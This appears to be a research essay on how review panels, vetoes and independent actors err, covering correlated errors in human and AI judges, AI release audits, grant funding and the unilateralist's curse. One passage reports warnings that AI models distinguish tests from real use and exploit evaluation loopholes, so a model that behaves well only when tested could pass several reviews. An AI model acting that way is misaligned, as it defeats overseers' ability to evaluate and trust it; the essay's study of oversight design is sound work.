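If twelve reviewers have such similar training that the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.9, they are worth only 1.1 independent reviewers. A panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent reviewers. Averaging the twelve scores reduces chance variation to 29 percent of a single member's, so the panel is much more consistent than one member but almost as biased.

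The value of 0.9 is illustrative, because Arbuzov has not estimated bias in any real panel. His formula applies to averaged scores and does not give the probability that several vetoes fail together. He also simulates hiring by three interviewers who either average their scores or each hold a veto. He measured how much a group's share of hires, relative to its share of applicants, varied between employers. As the biases of each employer's interviewers went from uncorrelated to identical, this variation rose from 0.32 to 0.50 with averaging and from 0.31 to 0.48 with vetoes. Changing the rule made almost no difference to the effect of shared bias, but choosing interviewers with different biases reduced it under either rule. A reviewer who sits at two stages brings the same bias to both, so a second stage adds less if it uses the same people.

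Studies of AI judges apply the same formula to correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that human panels are roughly twice as independent. But the answer key was the majority view of the same pool of people who made up those panels, and labelling sentences differs greatly from reviewing a grant or a frontier model.

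Average correlation can also mislead. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

A funder or safety board can't detect shared bias by checking how often its reviewers agree. In Arbuzov's model, the bias two reviewers share cancels out when they are compared. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees assess the same papers, but a shared bias would make such committees agree more. Arbuzov proposes having reviewers repeatedly score cases with known answers, which separates chance from bias and shows how much of the bias they share. For releases, an organizer could include models with planted flaws among those under review. Finding cases with known answers would be much harder for research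 proposals, because nobody may know for years which ones were good.

### Where shared errors come from

Grant reviewers may have trained in the same places, worked with the same people and heard the same arguments about which research is promising. If two funders also ask the same expert for advice, one mistaken opinion can lead both to reject a proposal. Applying to the second funder then adds little to the applicant's chance of getting funded.

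Using the same AI judge would have a similar effect. The near-perfect correlations from resampling suggest that funders who sorted applications with one language model would discard many of the same proposals. Different models can also give similar scores if they learned from similar data. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the scores of 13 AI judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on two datasets with human reference labels, but 0.71 on one whose labels came from GPT-4. The paper attributes this to the judges having trained on similar scoring guides. Correlations between scores also rise when judges are right together, so they are only indirect evidence of shared error.

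Reviewers of AI releases can make the same mistakes because they rely on the same tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If a company, an outside tester and a government institute all run the same tests, a model that behaves well only when tested can pass all three reviews.

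Outside reviewers may also depend on evidence that the developer supplies. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts and other material from Anthropic. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* report, a later Anthropic report's section on the risks of automating AI research relied substantially on the company's unpublished evaluations, monitoring and staff survey. If such material omits a problem, both the developer and the outside reviewer can miss it.

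The terms of a review can also lead reviewers to make the same mistakes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits that counted as external even though the developer chose and paid the assessor and set the scope. In some cases, the developer may also have been able to block publication of bad results. Under these terms, an assessor who wants to be hired again has some of the same reasons as the company's own staff to overlook a problem.

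Safety techniques can share weaknesses too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if their failures always coincide. They then judge which of seven general problems could defeat each of seven alignment techniques. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor share almost all their weaknesses. All three rely on the usual way of building language models and on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. The analysis rests on argument rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. If they are right, a portfolio of many research projects could still leave the same dangers uncovered.

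### What makes reviewers differ

Choosing reviewers from different organizations does not ensure that their errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues had three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. In a wider comparison of leading models, pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google models. Kohli found that the three highest correlations were between models from different families.

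Adding five smaller, less accurate models to six leading ones did more, roughly doubling the effective panel size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the more independent panel was not always more accurate. On the same test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed panel. On a dataset of safety judgments, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 percent against 68.0 percent.

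When each reviewer can veto a deployment, the protection a new reviewer adds depends on how many dangerous models they would stop that the others would pass. Suppose the existing reviewer passes 20 percent of dangerous models. If a new reviewer passes only 10 percent, but the existing reviewer also passes all of those, 10 percent still get through. If the new reviewer instead passes 30 percent but makes mistakes independently of the existing reviewer, only 6 percent get through. The less accurate reviewer is therefore the better addition, provided they don't reject many more good models.

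Reviewers are more likely to make mistakes on different candidates if their data, methods and incentives differ. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose changes to all three. Auditors would get secure access to unpublished information, including a model's internals and training, so they don't have to rely on the company's account. They would choose their own measures rather than only validating the company's. Brundage and colleagues also call for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

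A different method can help even when the evidence is the same. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that the staff survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR could therefore challenge the company's interpretation without collecting new data. But reanalysis cannot uncover a danger that left no trace in the material supplied, so auditors also need to run their own tests.

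Keeping reviewers apart has a drawback if it leaves them less well informed. Two reviewers who see results from the same excellent test will make correlated errors, but each may make far fewer errors than they would without it. A board could give every member the essential evidence, have them record separate verdicts before they confer, and ask at least one to investigate by other means.

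## How do reviewers and applicants adapt to the structure?

So far, every reviewer has had the same pass rates in every arrangement. But real reviewers may approve more readily if they know a colleague will check their work, and researchers may write different proposals if only one foundation will read them.

### Setting the bar

Sah and Stiglitz also let reviewers choose how strict to be. Each reviewer estimates a candidate's value with some random error and approves if the estimate is above a cut-off. A higher cut-off means fewer false approvals but more false rejections. Reviewers pick the most profitable cut-off, knowing which structure they work in but not what the other reviewer thought of a particular candidate.

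Reviewers in a polyarchy typically set a higher bar than reviewers in a hierarchy, and Sah gives two reasons. First, nobody checks a candidate after a reviewer in a polyarchy approves it. Second, the other reviewer has already rejected some of the candidates that a reviewer sees, so the pool is worse than it was at the start. In a hierarchy, both reviewers can be more lenient because each may catch the other's mistakes.

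Suppose a good project is worth 1, a bad one is worth −1, and the error in a reviewer's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2. Estimates then range from −1 to 3 for good projects and from −3 to 1 for bad ones. A reviewer who uses a cut-off of 1 approves half of the good projects and none of the bad ones. Lowering the cut-off to −1 means approving all of the good projects and half of the bad ones.

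If 40 percent of projects are good, reviewers in a polyarchy do best with the strict bar, together approving three quarters of the good projects and no bad ones, for a value of 0.30 per project. Reviewers in a hierarchy do best with the lenient bar, approving all the good projects and a quarter of the bad ones, for a value of 0.25. Sah and Stiglitz prove that with equal stakes and errors of this kind, the polyarchy does better whenever fewer than half the projects are good, and the hierarchy whenever more than half are.

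When reviewers can adjust their bars, a better pool of projects favors the hierarchy. With fixed pass rates it favored the polyarchy, which approves more projects, both good and bad. When good projects are scarce, reviewers raise their bars until no bad project gets through. They then reject many good projects, and the polyarchy's second chance lets it approve some of these without approving any bad ones. When good projects are plentiful, reviewers lower their bars, and the hierarchy's second check becomes more useful.

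Independent reviewers may still choose the wrong bar for the system as a whole, a problem that Sah and Stiglitz call a selection externality. Each firm in their polyarchy keeps the profit from every project it approves, including some that the other firm would have approved anyway. The first firm's approval of those projects adds nothing to the economy, and they are disproportionately good, so leniency looks more profitable to each firm than it is for the economy. If 65 percent of projects are good in the example above, two strict firms earn 0.49 per project between them. Either could raise its own share from 0.24 to 0.31 by switching to the lenient bar, but if both switch, the total falls to 0.39. Foundations that want credit for successful grants could likewise set their bars too low, but foundations that cared only about the total good done, whoever paid for it, would have no incentive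 to do so.

### Could one decider simply move its bar?

If reviewers can adjust their standards, a single funder worried about missing good research could become more lenient, and a single safety board worried about dangerous models could become stricter, so it isn't obvious that either needs a second reviewer.

The example above doesn't settle this for AI releases because it assumes that a strict enough bar stops every bad candidate, which test results can't guarantee. The next table instead assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so a dangerous model can occasionally look very safe. It uses the earlier research and release examples, in which each reviewer approves 80 percent of good candidates and 20 percent of bad ones. In the "best bar" columns, reviewers instead all use the same cut-off, chosen to give the best joint result.

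| Arrangement | Research, fixed bar | Research, best bar | Release, fixed bar | Release, best bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2.22 | 2.42 | −1.28 | 0.13 |
| Two in parallel | 2.56 | 2.56 | −2.74 | 0.21 |
| Two in series | 1.88 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| One decider who averages two reviewers' estimates | – | 2.64 | – | 0.38 |

The objection is partly right. Moving the approval threshold makes a single release reviewer modestly beneficial instead of worse than a ban, and it nearly eliminates the difference between the two structures for research.

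But changing the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce false approvals to 1.2 percent, the single release reviewer has to reject 72 percent of good models. Two reviewers in series approve about as many dangerous models, 1.3 percent, but reject only 53 percent of good ones, because the second reviewer adds new information.

In the last row, one person who hears two independent estimates and averages them does better than either pair of yes-or-no reviewers. The case for a second independent review is therefore not automatically a case for a second body with the power to decide. Sah would reply that people communicate imperfectly, so much of what an expert knows never reaches the person deciding. A single decider can also be wrong about the stakes. If the release reviewer believed that a dangerous model would do a tenth of the harm it really does, the bar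 that seemed best would yield −1.13. Two reviewers in series who shared this belief would yield −0.56, which is better but still worse than a ban.

### Voting as if the others are right

Reviewers who think carefully about a unanimity rule may vote against their own judgment. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed this for juries. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt can reason that, in that case, eleven other people saw evidence of guilt, so it may be rational to vote to convict. If jurors reason this way, requiring unanimity can increase both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals.

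The same reasoning applies to a safety board whose members can each veto a release. In the release example, a model with two approvals and one objection is too unlikely to be good to release, so a doubter on a board of three should veto honestly. A model with three approvals and one objection is likely enough to be good, so a doubter on a board of four who assumes that the others approve should sometimes approve too.

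If every member reasons like this, a board of four approves 42 percent of good models and 0.27 percent of dangerous ones. A board of ten does worse on both, approving 34 percent of good models and 0.50 percent of dangerous ones. Each of its members votes to approve about half of the models that worry them, relying on the other nine.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) argues in reply that this model leaves out two features of real juries. Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal. With either feature, jurors often have good reason to vote honestly. A safety board could likewise share its findings before voting, or treat one objection as a reason for more testing instead of a final refusal. It could also require only four approvals out of five. Members of the example board then do best by voting honestly, and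 the value per model is 0.60, compared with 0.32 when all five have a veto and vote strategically.

It is unclear how many reviewers would think this way. They would need a good idea of how reliable their colleagues are, and they may fear being blamed for personally approving a dangerous model more than this reasoning assumes.

### Working less because others will check

Reviewers must also decide how much effort to put into investigating. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, studied committees whose members put effort into gathering information and then vote. Members gather too little because everyone benefits from what one member learns, but that member does all the work of learning it. Requiring unanimity or near-unanimity to overturn the status quo can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough, because a member's work matters only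 when the other votes leave the decision open. On an honest five-member board where each member has a veto, four members who each approve 80 percent of good models will all approve a given good model 41 percent of the time. If they each approve only 60 percent, this falls to 13 percent, and the fifth member's research will usually make no difference.

Members' leanings also affect how much they investigate. Requiring more votes for one decision favors the other, so members who already lean toward the favored decision have less reason to investigate (Zhao 2019, *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*). But Zhao finds that if the designer can choose the members as well as the rule, the best committee uses unanimity. Who sits on a board can thus determine whether vetoes encourage or discourage investigation. Free-riding also limits the best size for a committee. *Appointed learning for the common good*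 (2022) finds that under majority voting, the best committee is small but always has more than one member.

In the laboratory experiments of *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, participants who had to fix the amount of evidence in advance collected too much. Those who could gather evidence piece by piece did better overall, especially when the group had to be unanimous. Groups that decided by majority were particularly hasty and inaccurate. A unanimity requirement may sometimes usefully slow a group down, an effect that free-riding theory alone would not predict.

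### Sagan's warning about redundant guards

Safety engineers often add backup parts so that a system keeps working if a part fails. After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted to protect American nuclear facilities similarly, by adding guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the facilities less secure. The more guards there are, the more likely it is that one is working for the attackers. Guards who know that others are on duty may also be less vigilant, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

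Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, compares the last effect to drivers going faster when they wear seat belts. Similarly, an AI company could shorten its own tests because an outside body would also examine the model. Norman's fourth problem is that dedicated employees get around safety measures that hinder their work, for instance by propping open locked doors.

Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of slack checking. It crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but the crash doesn't prove this. The reviewers could have worked hard and still missed the fault if they had all relied on the same mistaken document.

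Whether adding guards helps depends on how much it makes each of them shirk. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. The whole force is then 84 percent effective with two guards and useless with six. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) changed only how individual effectiveness falls. If each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there well past 15 guards. Bunn noted that nobody had published data on which of these is closest to the truth.

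Bunn also noted that a larger force can make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might fight if there were more of them. A large force can also require two people for critical tasks, so that one traitor cannot act alone. A safety reviewer who expects to be overruled might similarly speak up if a second reviewer were likely to agree.

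*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Infiltration by insiders made hiring more guards backfire, while shirking wasted resources and worsened the infiltration problem. Overconfidence alone did not cause hiring to backfire, but it left the facility more exposed to insiders. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they help clarify the argument but are not evidence about real guards.

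For AI releases, moderate shirking would more likely cancel the benefit of another veto than make matters worse. In the release example, a third veto raises the value per model from 0.18 to 0.38. If adding a third reviewer led all three to approve 15 percent of models without checking them, the value would be 0.19. Organizers could measure shirking. Bunn proposed doing this with the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage, although guards know when those are happening. The planted flaws suggested earlier for detecting shared bias could also reveal careless reviewing, as long as reviewers didn't know which models had them.

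### What applicants do

The structure also affects what people propose. Sah and Stiglitz consider inventors who receive a bonus of 1 for every accepted project and a fixed benefit U for every project they create, accepted or not. Inventors can put their effort into good projects or bad ones. A polyarchy attracts more good projects than a hierarchy if p1 + p2 is less than 1 and

```
U > p1 × p2 / (1 − p1 − p2)
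```

If reviewers are strict, approving half of good projects and a tenth of bad ones, the threshold for U is 0.125. When inventors care only about acceptance (U = 0), the hierarchy gives better incentives. A good project is 25 times as likely as a bad one to pass both reviews, but only about four times as likely to pass at least one. If inventors also find developing a project worthwhile in itself, the absolute difference between a good and a bad project's chance of acceptance matters more. That difference is 56 percentage points in the polyarchy and 24 in the hierarchy.

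For alignment researchers, U could include a salary while they write a proposal, or what they learn from writing it. But reviewers who approve 80 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones have p1 + p2 = 1, so the condition fails for any U. If all reviewers had these approval rates, adding funders would not improve the mix of proposals, though the additional funders might still find more of the good ones.

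Sah expects unfamiliar ideas to suffer most under strict gatekeeping. If reviewers almost always reject such ideas, inventors will rarely develop them, however profitable they might be. A researcher who depends on one foundation has a similar reason to propose what that foundation is known to like. The foundation then receives mostly conventional proposals and may conclude there are few unconventional ideas to fund. Its reviews also become less informative, because applicants who know its criteria can write proposals that meet them whether or not the research is good.

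When there are several reviewers, applicants can shop for a lenient one, much as makers of medical devices in Europe can choose who certifies their products. Suppose an AI developer needs approval from one outside auditor and may try five in turn. If each auditor independently passes 20 percent of dangerous models, a developer who keeps trying will get a dangerous model approved 67 percent of the time. The auditors form a polyarchy, because approval from any one of them is enough. Sah and Stiglitz note that if reviewers label the candidates they reject, the next reviewer can apply a different standard to them. If the five auditors had to disclose their refusals, the last one could see that a model had already failed four reviews.

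Applicants may also try to influence the reviewers. *A Capture Theory of Committees* analyzes an applicant who can bribe committee members. Only one member becomes informed about the project, because the others free-ride. The uninformed members are still worth including because they make the committee's approval more expensive to buy. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that an honest panel and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when the vote is unanimous. It gives the example of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which responded to this problem by acquitting defendants whom every judge had voted to convict.

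### Who appoints the reviewers

When reviewers leave, someone has to choose their replacements. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz study organizations in which able managers are better at recognizing able successors. They find that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people make the appointments, because each person's good or bad judgment affects more posts.

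Suppose there are ten management posts. A good manager picks a good successor 80 percent of the time, and a bad manager does so 40 percent of the time. In the long run, two thirds of managers are good on average, whether one manager appoints all ten successors or each appoints their own. But the chance that three or fewer of the ten are good is 13 percent if one manager appoints them all and 2 percent if each appoints their own successor.

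Sah doubts that careful selection solves the problem, though defenders of centralization often argue that an organization will choose more carefully when so much depends on a few people. Sah grants that selection on merit is better than bribery or nepotism, but candidates learn to pass the selection process without being any better at the job, and the process changes more slowly than the abilities an organization needs. The swings between good and bad periods can also lower average performance, because the good periods don't make up for the bad ones if each additional good manager adds less than the one before. A foundation that gives ten people independent budgets runs the same risk if its director chooses all ten.

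## When is one over-optimistic actor enough to cause harm?

Often nobody chooses how many reviewers a decision needs, as the designer of an organization does in Sah and Stiglitz's model. Any laboratory with the right skills can publish a way to make a dangerous virus, and any company that has trained an AI model can put its weights online. These actors form a polyarchy, even if nobody intended one, because any one of them can go ahead alone.

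In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed that when any one of several actors can act alone, harmful actions will happen too often, even if all of them want to do good. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their hypothetical cases, any of twenty advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead.

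One real case is that of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but nobody knows how many considered it and decided against it. The case is therefore better evidence that one optimist can do serious damage than that the risk grows with the number of people able to act.

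### The model

Several actors can each take the same action, and its true value does not depend on who takes it. Each actor estimates that value with an independent random error, so the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. As in Sah and Stiglitz's model, the actors share one aim, here the common good, and differ only in their estimates of the action's value.

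Take the standard deviation of the errors, roughly their typical size, as the unit of value, and suppose the errors follow a bell curve. If an action's true value is −1, an actor takes it only after overestimating it by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16 percent of the time. If q is this probability and m is the number of actors, then

```
P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − q)^m
```

With five actors, someone takes the harmful action 58 percent of the time. This figure comes from the earlier formula for false approvals in a polyarchy, with q in place of p2.

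The problem reverses when any one actor can block an action. An action worth +1 looks good to each actor 84 percent of the time, but all five approve it only 42 percent of the time.

| Number of actors | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead if any one can take it | Good action (+1) goes ahead if any one can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 71% |
| 5 | 58% | 42% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
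| 20 | 97% | 3% |

Bostrom and colleagues treat such blocking as the same curse in reverse. Their main example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect an honest judgment that a resolution would do harm.

The curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins and often pays too much. The average of many independent estimates is usually close to the truth, but the highest tends to be too high, and the error grows with the number of estimates. The highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so if the standard deviation is 1, an action worth −1 will typically look slightly beneficial to the most optimistic of five actors.

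The size of the errors matters as much as the number of actors. If the action were worth −3, at least one of the five actors would take it less than 1 percent of the time. If it were worth −1 but the errors were twice as large, at least one would take it 84 percent of the time. The curse is therefore worst for actions whose value is hard to judge. The curse also depends on the errors being independent, since actors who all make the same mistakes behave like a single actor. Independent errors make unilateral action more dangerous, though they also make it safer to rely on several actors with vetoes.

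### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who could take or block an action alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

The first is to share information and reasoning before anyone acts. This requires actors to know who the others are and to have time to confer. The information must also be safe to share, which it is not when the disputed action is disclosing it. Well-briefed people may still disagree. According to a theorem by Robert Aumann, perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know one another's conclusions cannot disagree, but Sandberg (2012) conceded in *Unilateralist*, an email to a discussion list, that pooling knowledge works less well in practice.

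Actors who cannot confer can instead set a higher bar for acting, as reviewers in a polyarchy typically do. Like the strategic jurors, each actor considers only the case in which their decision matters, which is when everyone else has decided against the action, and asks what the action is probably worth in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best bar when the values of possible actions average zero and vary as much as the errors in the actors' estimates. Two actors should each act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. With a bar of 1, four actors take an action worth −1 about 9 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, and still take one worth +1 about 94 percent of the time.

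Sometimes the evidence is too crude for actors to set a higher bar. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes actors who see only a green or a red light that is right 75 percent of the time. In a large enough group, it is better for each actor to act on only some green lights. If good and bad actions are equally common and equally important, five actors should each act on 43 percent of them. Compared with acting on every green light, this lowers the chance that someone takes a bad action from 76 percent to 43 percent, and the chance that someone takes a good one from nearly 100 percent to 86 percent.

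An actor can adjust its bar for acting without communicating with the others, but it must know roughly how many others there are, how large their errors are and how common good actions are. The others must also adjust their bars. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could calculate the right adjustment.

The last remedy is to defer to a group decision or an authority while keeping one's own opinion. "The Unilateralist's Curse" summarizes this as "comply in action, defy in thought." Actors can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where scientists agreed on guidelines for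 resuming the work.

Deference requires a procedure that covers everyone able to act. If each country has its own law, the most permissive country decides. Someone must also choose who votes. Polling only those who can take the action leaves out people the action would affect and people who never developed the ability to take it because they thought it was a bad idea.

The following table compares the remedies for five actors, again with possible actions centered on zero and varying as much as the errors do.

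| How the five decide | Average value per possible action |
|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 0.21 |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 0.28 |
| Each acts only above the best common bar (about 1.1) | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 0.35 |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 0.36 |
| They know the true value | 0.40 |

Five people acting freely do worse than one person chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest, an example Bostrom and colleagues use only as an illustration. But if all five use the right threshold for acting, they do better than that one person, because each may spot a good action that the others miss.

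These figures assume that everyone complies. If all five use the higher bar, someone takes an action worth −1 about 8 percent of the time. If one of them ignores it and acts on any positive estimate, the figure rises to 21 percent. A norm of restraint therefore works poorly when the people most eager to act are the least likely to follow it.

### Does conformity suppress good dissent?

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, objects that many great advances came from people who defied the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding or promotion already put strong pressure on people to conform, and a principle of conformity would add to it. Hornbein thinks people already understand the dangers where real caution is needed, as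 with weapons technology, and that well-meaning loners are a minor factor there.

Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that universal conformity might have made history worse, and the 2013 version calls it embarrassing that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures. They add that even if the curse has done good overall, it may have done so by offsetting excessive deference to authority. In that case, removing the curse helps only if the deference has also weakened, as they think it may have in modern science, where researchers are rewarded for being original and first.

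Their other explanation is luck. Many separate acts of defiance might amount to one large bet that science and innovation would turn out well, and a single bet can pay off even if it was unwise. If this is the right explanation, past successes are no argument against conforming now. The historical record alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The objection is weaker against the third remedy, which restricts only what people do. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* suggested a similar compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." But that compromise doesn't help when speaking out is the disputed action. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that a wider vote, including the public, might have supported him. That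 reply makes the principle more plausible, but it also lets a would-be leaker assume that the public would support the leak.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the model but argues that institutions often manage the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for further tests, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Likewise, most new businesses may be bad bets, but society gains from letting people try them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and thinks future AI could be all three. People who estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster have little data to check their estimates against, so those estimates can differ widely. In the model, larger errors make the curse worse.

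### When actors want different things

A further objection is that real actors differ in their aims as well as their estimates. Another of Hornbein's commenters argues that Galileo and the Church had different values, and that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in the actions the papers exposed. When aims differ, a person may act alone without having overestimated anything.

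Economists who study the deliberate cooling of the planet call a related problem free driving. *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* describes how the country that wants the most cooling can impose its choice on the rest if cooling is cheap. That country might know exactly what its program will do and prefer a cooler climate. Pooling information or reminding it that optimists tend to overestimate benefits would not stop it. The other countries would need an agreement it has reason to keep, an authority that can overrule it, or the ability to undo what it does.

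Bostrom and colleagues' argument still holds as a claim about honest mistakes. People who share aims can still take harmful unilateral action, and conflicting aims give people additional reasons to do so. But conformity can be harmful when the group's own aims are bad. The 2013 version gives the example of a mafia cartel that any one boss can destroy by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves whenever he sees fit.

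The model also assumes that an action's value does not depend on who takes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the curse to AI developers who rush to build very powerful AI because each believes that its rivals would handle it less safely. Such a developer would rather build the system itself than let a rival build it, so being first may seem worthwhile even if it would prefer that nobody built one. Lowering its estimate of the technology's benefits would therefore not be enough to stop it from rushing. It would also need to doubt that it is safer than its rivals, or get them to agree to wait.

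### What others can still correct

The curse is most dangerous when the first actor's decision cannot be reversed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that once a model's weights are available for download, nobody can withdraw every copy or ensure that every copy gets a safety update. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use and withdraw it. Mistakenly offering a hosted model can still do harm before anyone notices, but the company or a regulator has a chance to limit the harm.

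Scientific findings are also hard to take back. In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order gene fragments. They wanted to show that scientists could make the virus in a laboratory and might use it to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Two leading journals rejected the paper before a third published it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). The first two may have had reasons other than danger, but the case shows how little protection one journal's refusal gives. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the experiment was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that ought to be left alone. If each of 100 scientists had an independent 1 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be 63 percent.

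When an action is irreversible, the chance that someone takes it by mistake also grows over time. Actors who decide against publishing can reconsider the next year, but publication can't be undone, so a group that needs lasting restraint has to keep making the right decision. If the five actors in the model reconsidered a harmful action every year with new, independent errors, the chance that someone had taken it would rise from 58 percent in the first year to 93 percent by the third.

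If others can reverse an action, the most optimistic actor no longer determines the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues warn that the result may still be a wasteful tug-of-war. Finus and Furini (2022) describe a study of what happens when countries can cancel one another's attempts to cool the planet. No country can then impose its preferred temperature, so countries either cooperate or escalate their opposing efforts. Finus and Furini find these scenarios far-fetched, "a mix of science fiction and war games".

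Withholding information is easier to reverse than publishing it, but the delay can do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralize, and they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains that withholding the sequence also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

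Withholding a model's weights may similarly delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. In Commey's baseline example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the model, while defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have one. Publishing the weights could therefore help more defenders than sophisticated attackers, but it would also equip less capable criminals who might never have found a substitute. These acquisition times are assumptions, and Commey finds that each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, is best under some assumptions.

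## How well can reviewers recognise promising research?

In the research examples so far, reviewers approve 80 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones. Nobody has measured these rates for alignment research. The closest evidence comes from a conference that sent the same papers to two committees, and from a small experiment in which AI safety researchers rated the same proposals.

### Two committees, the same papers

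In 2014 the program chairs of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested their own reviewing. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that they had two committees independently review the same 170 of the 1,678 submissions. They divided the reviewers at random, but split the area chairs, who supervise the reviewing, by hand so that both committees had the right expertise. Authors had to write a separate rebuttal to each committee. The conference acted as a polyarchy for these 170 papers, because it accepted any paper that either committee would have accepted.

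NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with about 10 percent of that year's submissions. According to Arbuzov, one committee rejected 49.5 percent of the papers that the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6 percent in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the 2021 committees disagreed about 23 percent of the papers they both reviewed.

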